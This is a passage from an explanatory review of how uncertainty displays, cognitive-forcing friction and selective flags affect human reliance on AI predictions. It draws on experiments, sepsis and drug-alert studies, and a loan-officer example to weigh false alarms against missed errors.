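The gain is surprising at first because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers carried a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges may have helped by prompting people to check other sources, which would have given them information beyond their own knowledge and the system's answer. If so, a hedge would do less for a loan officer who has no time or means to look anything up.

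A hedge at the start of a language model's answer covers the whole answer, which can contain a dozen claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted the medical task to test whether more detailed displays would help. Their 192 participants saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, with one of three displays or none. A bar gave a single percentage for the whole answer. A diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. Red highlighting marked words the model had given a low probability when generating them.

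| Display | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Percentage bar | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting raised agreement with the AI by almost the same amount when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) as when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the benefit and the harm cancelled out. One reason may be that a word's probability measures how predictable the word is, not whether the claim is true. A model can split its probability between two synonyms in a true sentence and assign a high probability to a false date. Readers may also have assumed that the unmarked words had been verified.

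The diagram had a different effect. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers, yet they clicked on links in 32% of cases instead of 56%, and ran web searches in 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without leaving the page. This would be efficient if the percentages were reliable, but they came from the model's own estimates, which are often too high even for wrong answers. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with better estimates. If Kim and colleagues' hedges helped by making people check other sources, a detailed and convincing display could do harm by persuading people that checking is unnecessary.

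### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Suppose the loan officer's screen shows 90% confidence, but the model is right in only 60% of such cases. An officer who is 75% sure of the opposite answer, and is right that often, will accept the model's answer because its displayed confidence is higher. By the formula in the previous section, if their errors are independent, the model is right in only a third of these disagreements. Underconfidence causes the reverse mistake. If the screen shows 60% and the model is right in 90% of such cases, the same officer will overrule the model, although it is right in three quarters of these disagreements.

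People can't easily detect such a mismatch from the display alone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 2025) asked 373 participants to judge whether ten written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a fictitious AI's verdict, shown on a slider from −50 (certain lie) to +50 (certain truth), and participants answered on an identical slider. Their answers were further from the AI's when it was more confident, especially when it called an account a lie. The researchers link this partly to a general presumption that people tell the truth and to the social risk of accusing someone.

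Two features of the design weaken this finding. The researchers assigned confidence levels at random, so the more accurate version of the AI was right about 89% of the time whether its confidence was low or high, and high confidence was no extra reason to follow it. The distance between the participant's slider and the AI's also tends to grow with the AI's confidence, even if the participant ignores the AI. Someone who always answers +10 is 15 points away from a verdict of −5 and 55 points away from a verdict of −45. Anyone who leans towards believing people will therefore seem to reject confident accusations most strongly. The loss in performance is harder to explain by the design. With the accurate AI's help, participants separated true accounts from false ones with an AUROC of 0.76, while the AI alone reached 0.90.

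Those participants never learned which accounts were true. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people can correct for a misleading display surprisingly fast when they get feedback. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The animation contained equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only usable clue. The AI was right half the time.

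For one group, confidence above 50% usually meant the AI was right. For a second group, the confidence scores were too high, and the best cutoff was 75%. For a third, they were too low, and the best cutoff was 25%. Accuracy in these three groups rose from 55–62% in the first ten rounds to 86–88% in the last ten. In the fourth group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy there rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the group never learned the pattern well enough to exceed 60% in the last 20 rounds.

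Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns displayed confidence c into the person's belief v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is their sensitivity to the displayed number. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the display at face value, while anyone with w = 0 ignores it. After each round, the person compares their belief with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. b changes by the difference times a learning rate, and w changes by the difference times another learning rate and the log-odds of the displayed confidence.

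The estimated starting values were about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A typical participant therefore began by believing that an AI showing 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time, and that one showing 90% was right about 89% of the time. If an AI showing 90% is then wrong, the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI lower the person's belief at 90% to about 82% and their belief at 50% to about 55%. Most of the change is in b, so a single confident error makes people doubt the AI's other answers too. In the reversed condition, participants who learned successfully also had to bring w below zero. Those who failed ended with w close to zero, which means they had stopped using the displayed confidence but hadn't learned that higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right.

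The experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores were designed so that when the AI showed the first group 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time, and someone who read the scores perfectly would have judged 97% of the rounds correctly. Few real confidence scores separate right from wrong answers nearly as well. Participants also had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's, and the AI was wrong in about half the rounds, which gave them far more mistakes to learn from than an accurate tool would.

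Lenders and courts rarely get prompt feedback. A borrower may take years to default, and loan officers see outcomes only for applicants who were approved, who may differ from those for whom the uncertainty display is most misleading.

A person who learns one correction for a model's confidence scores applies it to everyone. If the scores are too high for loan applicants with foreign credit histories and too low for everyone else, a loan officer who mostly sees applicants from the second, larger group will learn to adjust scores upward. The officer will then trust the model even more in the cases where it is already overconfident. Fixing this requires either separate feedback for each group or a model whose confidence is accurate for each group.

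## Making people wait, ask or decide first

An officer can glance at an uncertainty display and accept the prediction anyway. Friction makes that harder, for example by having the officer wait half a minute, click to ask for the prediction, or record a decision first. Researchers call friction "cognitive forcing" when it is meant to make people reason about the case. In the best-known experiment, cognitive forcing made people much better at catching an AI's mistakes but did not raise their overall accuracy.

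### Interrupting a rule of thumb

Suppose the loan officer has seen a thousand of the tool's predictions, most of which looked sensible, and checking each one against the file takes several minutes. The officer will probably settle on a rule, such as "go along with the tool unless something looks odd", and apply it to both the 52% applicant and the 95% applicant. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that most people treat decision aids this way. They draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement from slow, effortful analysis. On their account, people rarely make the effort to analyse the explanation that comes with a suggestion. Instead, people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and may trust the system more even when it is wrong.

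Medicine faced a similar problem earlier, since many diagnostic errors come from bias and poor use of information rather than lack of knowledge. Hospitals responded with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that these measures improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases in advance. A general warning is similar to that teaching, because people receive it before they face the case where they need it.

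*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a rival account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. On this view, friction works by changing how much extra effort it takes to check a prediction. An officer who has to study the file anyway can compare it with the prediction with little extra effort.

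The two accounts suggest different remedies. If habit is the problem, an interruption may be enough. If effort is the problem, an officer won't spend an hour obtaining a foreign credit report just because of a pause, but might use a button that fetches it. A pause also provides no evidence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's preferred option, so people who consider an alternative get no help in assessing it.

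### Swapping ingredients with a fallible AI

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 online workers in the United States. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants chose which ingredient to remove, ideally the one with the most carbohydrates, and then picked a replacement that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten. The researchers compared six designs:

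- No AI: participants saw only the photograph and the lists.
- Explanation: they also saw the AI's suggestion at once, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of its four best replacements.
- Explanation plus confidence: this was the same, except that a message gave the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure.
- On demand: the suggestion and explanation appeared only if participants clicked a button.
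- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are the forcing designs. Each participant worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The simulated AI was wrong on three of each 12 questions, where it failed to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that was already low in them.

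The researchers pooled the two explanation designs and the three forcing designs. They published accuracy for all questions and for those where the AI was wrong. The figures below for questions where the AI was right are calculated from those two, so they are approximate.

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
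| Right ingredient removed, AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices correct, AI right | 17% | 46% | 41% |
| Both choices correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of participants who found the right ingredient. The share who removed the ingredient the AI had wrongly suggested fell from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI did far better on the same questions, so friction undid only part of the harm. Across all questions, the forcing and explanation designs did not differ significantly.

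The table suggests why. On the choice of ingredient, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. If both stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time. For an AI that was right 90% of the time, the net loss would be between two and three points. This threshold is very rough because the five-point loss could be due to chance, but it illustrates how rejecting correct advice can do more harm as a tool improves.

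The task also suited friction unusually well, because anyone who looked at the photograph could see the rice or bread that the AI had missed. A loan officer who pauses over a 52% prediction may find no such obvious mistake in the file, particularly if the uncertainty is due to chance.

The confidence message appeared only when the AI was unsure, so it was effectively a flag with a number attached. This makes it relevant to banks and courts that plan to flag uncertain predictions. The message did not differ significantly from the plain explanation on any performance measure or rating. If people are following a rule of thumb, a flag alone may not interrupt it, and may have to come with a wait or a task.

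But this is weak evidence against flags. The published counts imply only about 44 sets of answers per design, each with three wrong suggestions, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. There is also too little data to tell whether waiting, asking or deciding first worked best. The AI's uncertainty was also simulated, and a flag can help people catch errors only if it tends to appear beside wrong suggestions.

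Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The main evidence for the trade-off is that participants who trusted and liked a system less did better when it was wrong. This doesn't show that unpleasant designs work better, because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

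### People who enjoy thinking

Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking Need for Cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split their participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, making people wait, ask or decide first raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. The researchers concluded that these designs could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

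The gap between high and low scorers is much smaller on the easier measure. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, and both gains were significant. The researchers tested the two halves separately, so a significant gain in one and an uncertain gain in the other does not prove that forcing helped one more than the other.

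High scorers may also have had more room to improve. With the explanation designs, they removed the wrongly suggested ingredient 77% of the time when the AI was wrong. Low scorers, who made more mistakes of their own, did so 50% of the time. Forcing also lowered high scorers' trust in the system, from 3.89 to 3.56, and made them less willing to use it, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. So if a bank let its officers turn the friction off, those it helped most might be the first to do so.

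Later research found similar differences between users. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, another team tested three forcing designs with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with low Need for Cognition. This task is much closer to bail or sentencing than the meal task was, so the designs' failure is serious evidence against forcing in those settings. One possible reason for the failure is that people can't see an error in a violence prediction the way they can see overlooked rice in a meal.

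Researchers at Beijing Normal University observed how 1,000 students used ChatGPT and found a similar pattern. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a general willingness to think mattered more than the wish to find out whether a particular claim was accurate. However, asking a chatbot questions differs from reviewing a risk score, and the results are not direct evidence about friction.

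These differences among users also affect the people the tool assesses. If friction works only on some officers, how carefully an applicant's prediction is reviewed will depend on which officer opens the file.

### Does deciding first prevent anchoring?

An officer who writes down "lend" before seeing the "high risk" label has formed that view without the label's influence. Designers hope that deciding first will reduce both anchoring and automation bias. In bail and loan experiments described in a later section, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people made more accurate predictions with an algorithm's help if they recorded their own prediction first.

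Another experiment found no sign of anchoring. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 lay people to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania had been rearrested within three years. For each offender, participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no answer. They practised on 14 cases without help, learning the outcome each time, and then judged 25 cases with a statistical tool that was right about two times in three. Half saw the tool's probability along with the case, while the other half answered first, then saw the probability and could revise their answers.

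People who saw the tool's number at the start gave probabilities that differed from it by an average of 16.1 percentage points. Participants who decided first began 18.8 points away, but were only 13.3 points away after revising. If the number had acted as an anchor, the people who saw it at the start should have ended up closer to it than those who decided first.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that recording an estimate first may have made people more aware of the tool's influence. Those who did so reported revising 59% of their probabilities after seeing the tool's, compared with 36% among the others. The procedure may also have encouraged revision. Someone who enters 70% and then sees 45% will easily notice the difference, and being asked for a second answer can seem like a suggestion to move closer to the tool's figure.

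The extra step made no difference to the yes-or-no answers. These matched the tool's in 65.4% of cases in both groups, and accuracy was 57.6% for those who decided first and 57.4% for the rest. Participants who decided first agreed with the tool's yes-or-no prediction in 61.7% of cases before they saw its probability, and seeing it raised agreement by less than four points. When people rely on a tool this little, a design has little anchoring to prevent. The result shows that deciding first can draw people closer to a tool, but participants took a median of ten seconds per assessment, and officers who study a case for half an hour before deciding may react differently.

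Specialists who have already formed a view still move a long way towards an AI's. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A doctor who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's 60% gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, because the doctor moved half of the way to the AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and their estimates depended more on it under time pressure. The average weight in the rearrest experiment was 0.37.

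*Stuck on Suggestions* treats the movement as anchoring, but moving halfway can be sensible. If the errors of the doctor and the AI are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

σ²(doctor) / [σ²(doctor) + σ²(AI)],

where σ² is the variance of each one's errors. Equally accurate estimates call for a weight of exactly 0.5. If the doctor's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the best weight is 0.8. The stronger pull under time pressure is better evidence of a problem, because a deadline does not make the AI's estimate more accurate. Even that could be reasonable, though, if the deadline makes the doctor's own estimate worse.

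A clinical study of sleep recordings offers some support for bringing the AI in late. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared giving specialists AI help from the start with giving it as a final check, after they had marked the brief arousals in a recording. The specialists were detecting events rather than predicting them. Using the AI as a final check reduced systematic undercounting by about 24 percentage points compared with using it from the start, but timing alone made no significant difference to the accuracy of individual marks. The specialists still tended to prefer help from the start because it made them faster and more confident.

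The mixed evidence on deciding first also affects how to interpret experiments on other designs. In the census experiment on confidence scores, for example, everyone answered alone first, so the comparison group also got any benefit of that step.

### Delay or engagement

Most forcing designs combine a delay with an opportunity to think. People made to wait 30 seconds can study the case or look at their phones, and people who have to decide first also wait longer for the prediction. To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of delay, researchers need a group that waits just as long without having to think about the case.

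In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for writing, not predictions. Participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group could ask a chatbot to write text for them from the start. A second group started with only a tutoring mode, which helped them think, and could use the mode that wrote text once their draft contained a position and a supporting claim. For a third group, the writing mode was due to open after the same delay as for someone in the second group, whatever they had written. A fourth group worked without AI. All 398 participants then worked without AI help to check eight AI-written passages, half of which were flawed.

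| | Chatbot from the start | Access after a matched delay | Access after engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 min | 27.6 min | 28.0 min |
| Time spent checking | 22.2 min | 20.3 min | 17.4 min |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | 38.3% | 44.7% | 44.2% |

Compared with delay alone, required engagement seems to have made later checking faster but not more accurate. It cut checking time by almost three minutes, but people did not find significantly more errors. The differences in the last row could all be due to chance.

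The time-matched control group had two flaws. Su and colleagues recruited it afterwards instead of assigning people to it at random, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the writing mode when they should have. The matching still separated time spent from thinking done, because 38 of the 60 people in the group who got the writing mode before submitting had not yet written both a position and a supporting claim when they got it. Of those 38, 16 had an empty page.

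A similar test for lending would show one group of loan officers the prediction after they typed a reason for or against the loan, and show it to another group after a wait of the same length. The meal experiment comes closest to this test because it included both a wait and a decide-first design, but the researchers did not match the timing of the two.

The kind of thinking a design demands may also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts an AI had produced for five writing tasks, three of them with a planted error. After participants made a first judgement of each draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

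People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked through, so the experiment gives no good evidence that either question is better than none. When the researchers adjusted for the task and participants' traits, looking for assumptions was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than clicking through (odds ratio 0.45). Doing both exercises had no clear benefit either. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although the group that answered it accepted more flawed drafts than any other group. Ghosh and colleagues had everyone judge the draft once before the exercise, which may have reduced any benefit from the questions.

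Another way to make people think is to leave part of the explanation out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested such partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) reports that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. As in the meal experiment, the effect varied with Need for Cognition.

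*AI Watchdog* reports that people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but more than when they saw the complete solution. This counts against the idea that more mental work is always better. It fits the rival account based on effort, since a complete solution can be easier to check than one with missing steps. The finding about difficulty is also a reason to doubt that friction will help in uncertain cases, where people may feel least able to reason alone and so fall back on the tool.

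### What the extra time buys

A 30-second wait on each of 60 applications adds half an hour to an officer's day. Deciding first added less time in the rearrest experiment, about eight seconds for each case that participants had to answer twice. They took 14.9 minutes over their 40 cases instead of 11.4, and were no more accurate. In the writing experiment, total time did not differ significantly between groups, because people who spent longer on the essay spent less time checking.

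Employers may be less willing than researchers to accept these drawbacks. De Jong points out that workplaces often measure people by how many cases they finish, and that a company can lose customers to a rival whose tool gives the same advice without the delay. Experienced staff may find it tedious to wait for advice they could judge at once, while novices may learn from working alone first. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, so it can't show whether people keep thinking or learn to click through the extra step.

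In the meal experiment, friction helped only on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, but participants faced it on every question. Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose keeping the strongest friction for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's willingness to think.

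## Warning on some cases only: spillover, false alarms and repetition

Selective friction is a flag or an extra step that applies only to some cases or users. Designers choose it because attention is limited. If a loan officer has time to study only ten of the day's 60 applications closely, the choice of those ten matters. Marking every case, like giving a general warning, wouldn't show which predictions to doubt.

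But marking some cases can change how people treat the rest, and even a good flag falls mostly on correct predictions.

### An extra click on some topics

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested selective friction on 100 people in the United States who answered multiple-choice questions on four school subjects. Participants first took a quiz with five questions per subject. They then answered ten more per subject, this time with the option to click a button to see a language model's answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right.

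For 53 participants, the researchers added friction on every topic where the person's quiz score was higher than the model's accuracy. When they pressed the button, a message asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction and stated how many questions in ten the model got right and how many they could expect to get right. A second click showed the prediction. The other 47 participants needed only one click on every topic.

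| Topic | Model's accuracy | People given friction (of 53) | Accuracy, comparison group | Accuracy, friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often on all four topics, and accuracy did not change significantly on any of them. The researchers used an early model and made it worse at foreign policy and computer science so that more people would do better than it.

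The drop in biology is a spillover, an effect of friction on cases that have none, and it occurred on the topic where the model could help most. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may have concluded from the messages about other topics that the model was poor in general, or may have become more confident in themselves. Participants' estimates at the end fit both explanations. The friction group thought the model would get 55% of biology questions right, compared with 60% in the other group, and thought they would get 48% right on their own, compared with 40%. Those gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The spillover did not measurably lower biology scores, perhaps because the people who stopped clicking would have ignored the answer anyway.

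The result is harder to interpret because the message told people how accurate the model was as well as slowing them down. Some participants said afterwards that this information had put them off. The information was also rough. Someone who would normally get half the computer science questions right has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five in the quiz, and would then be told, wrongly, that they were better than the model.

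If a bank flags only applicants with foreign credit histories, its officers might start to consult the tool less for all applicants. Or they might treat a missing flag as a sign that the prediction is safe, as readers may have done with the unhighlighted words in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

People also adapt their requests to the friction. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 participants write short paragraphs with a chatbot under six kinds of friction, each applied to every exchange. One design showed the chatbot's answer for only 15 seconds at a time. One participant asked for single, easy-to-remember sentences, and another gave up on the answer and wrote the text alone. A different design rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, so a participant padded a request with strings of single letters. All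 six designs increased people's workload, and on average people took longer with each than when writing without AI.

Many participants said they would prefer friction that they could turn on or off to suit the task, which is an argument for making it selective. But the padded prompts suggest that if a bank requires a written reason for every flagged loan, officers may keep a stock sentence ready to paste.

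### When most flags mark correct predictions

Suppose the bank's tool makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 60 of the wrong predictions and 240 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 300 flagged predictions, 60 are wrong (one in five), compared with 40 of the 700 unflagged ones (about one in 18). A flagged prediction is therefore 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but an officer who investigates the flagged files will still find that the tool was right four times out of five.

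In general, if e is the tool's error rate, s the share of errors that the flag catches and f the share of correct predictions that it marks, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong is

s·e / [s·e + f·(1 − e)].

The bank can change this share by moving the threshold. The figures below are invented, apart from the middle row, which repeats the example.

| Threshold | Errors flagged (of 100) | Correct predictions flagged (of 900) | Share of flagged predictions that are wrong |
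|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Strict | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Middle | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Loose | 85 | 510 | 14% |
| Every case flagged | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches 25 more errors but adds 295 flags, so officers must review about 12 more files for each extra error. A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to mark an error, but the very strict one leaves 90 of the 100 errors unflagged.

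A flag that uses only the model's own probabilities will also mark many correct predictions. If a calibrated model always predicts the more probable of two outcomes, even its least certain predictions are right about half the time, so on average at least half the predictions the flag marks will be correct. Calling these false alarms is a little unfair, because a 52% prediction that turns out to be right was still uncertain, but the officer sees only that flagged predictions are usually right.

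Flags improve decisions only if the reviewer can tell which flagged predictions are wrong. If a reviewer reverses a share r of the 60 wrong predictions and a share w of the 240 correct ones, the number of correct decisions changes by 60r − 240w. Reviewing therefore helps only if the reviewer is more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong prediction as a correct one. A reviewer who reverses half the wrong predictions and a tenth of the correct ones gains six correct decisions from 300 reviews. The ratio of r to w must exceed two at the strict threshold and six at the loose one.

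When the tool is more accurate, a larger share of its warnings are false alarms. If the tool made only 50 errors, and the flag still caught 60% of them and marked the same proportion of correct predictions as before, only about one in nine flagged predictions would be wrong.

### Sepsis alerts

Hospital staff already work with ratios like these. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 hospitals were using in August 2025. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

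The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, and patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of them. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of the cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged developed sepsis, depending on the health system. The flag in the bank example also catches 60% of errors, and one in five of the cases it flags is an error, which falls inside this range. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 out of 100 in one system to 37 in another, so a threshold that works well in one hospital may work badly in another.

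Counting each patient once makes sepsis alerts look more accurate than they seem on a ward. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a model at three hospitals near Boston without adjusting it to local patients. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by hospital stay, but 24 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. According to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), many trainee doctors find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

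One remedy is to mute repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. When Tuttle and colleagues did the same, the model's AUROC in the hour-by-hour analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, which silences the alert when sepsis is close.

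### Drug alerts and fatigue

Hospitals have much longer experience with alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a risky drug or dose. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, where overriding means dismissing the warning and going ahead with the order. Researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for the loss of attention to frequent alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter.

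Doctors largely ignore the mildest alerts. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts, so many of the alerts doctors saw had almost no effect. But the hospital used stronger alerts for some kinds of problem than for others, so the differences are not due to the form of the alert alone.

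People who override most warnings may still be paying attention to them. In the bank example, a perfect reviewer would dismiss four flags out of five. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode an alert about high blood pressure in 742 of 1,243 cases, but in 283 of these they said they would measure the patient's blood pressure again. Collecting better evidence is a sensible response to uncertainty, and a flag on a loan prediction should encourage it.

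Alerts can also help overall even if most of them change nothing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. People also don't always pay less attention to alerts over time. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), an alert appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode it 37% of the time, with no significant trend from 2020 to 2024. The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology.

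Like prediction flags, drug alerts interrupt busy people, recur and often turn out to be unnecessary, so loan officers will probably tire of flags as doctors tire of alerts. But a doctor who dismisses a drug alert carries on with their own plan, whereas a loan officer who dismisses a flag usually goes along with the tool. Fatigue with flags would therefore bring back the automation bias they were meant to prevent. A drug alert also identifies a danger and often suggests what to do about it, while a flag based on entropy shows that the prediction is uncertain but not what to check.

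### A trial that stopped early

A hospital can make alerts harder to dismiss if people dismiss them too easily. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

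The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians to either a new alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert blocked the order unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or recorded that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, called this a "nearly hard stop", because a full hard stop blocks the order with no exceptions.

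Clinicians complied with 57% of the 194 alerts, meaning that they did not re-enter the order within ten minutes. In the comparison group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered the alert. But four patients did not get treatment they needed in time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive measure. Two others went without warfarin, for one day and three days. Their records showed no resulting harm, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

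Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert's benefits outweighed these harms, because finding out would require reviewing what happened to the patients who received both drugs. A bank that blocks every flagged loan until a second officer approves it would face a similar trade-off, because some of the delayed applicants will be good borrowers who need the money quickly.

The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective. Repetition of this alert alone can hardly explain the decline, because only 55 clinicians triggered it, about 3.5 times each on average. They may have been tired of other alerts, or have learned how to get around this one.

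### Choosing between false alarms and missed errors

Whoever sets a threshold has to weigh false alarms against missed errors, and people seem to do this poorly even when they know both rates. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran an experiment with 207 participants, most of them students. They told participants that they would lose $20 if a black ball came up, unless they paid $5 for protection. The researchers also told them how often a black ball came up and how often the warning was wrong, and asked how much they would pay for a warning.

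The table gives what three of these warnings are worth to someone who cares only about the average result.

| Warning | Black ball comes up 10% of the time | Black ball comes up 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| False alarm in a third of safe cases | $0 | $1.67 |
| Misses a third of black balls | $1.00 | $0 |

When black balls are rare, the sensible choice without a warning is to take the risk, which costs $2 on average. A perfect warning reduces this to 50 cents, because people pay for protection only one time in ten. But if the warning gives a false alarm in a third of safe cases, unnecessary protection adds $1.50, which cancels the benefit. When black balls are common, misses do more damage.

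Participants lowered their offers by about the same amount for both kinds of error, however common black balls were. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for warnings whose only errors were false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues found that neither attitudes to risk nor mistakes in estimating probabilities fully explained this. They think many people noticed that a warning was unreliable without considering which way it erred.

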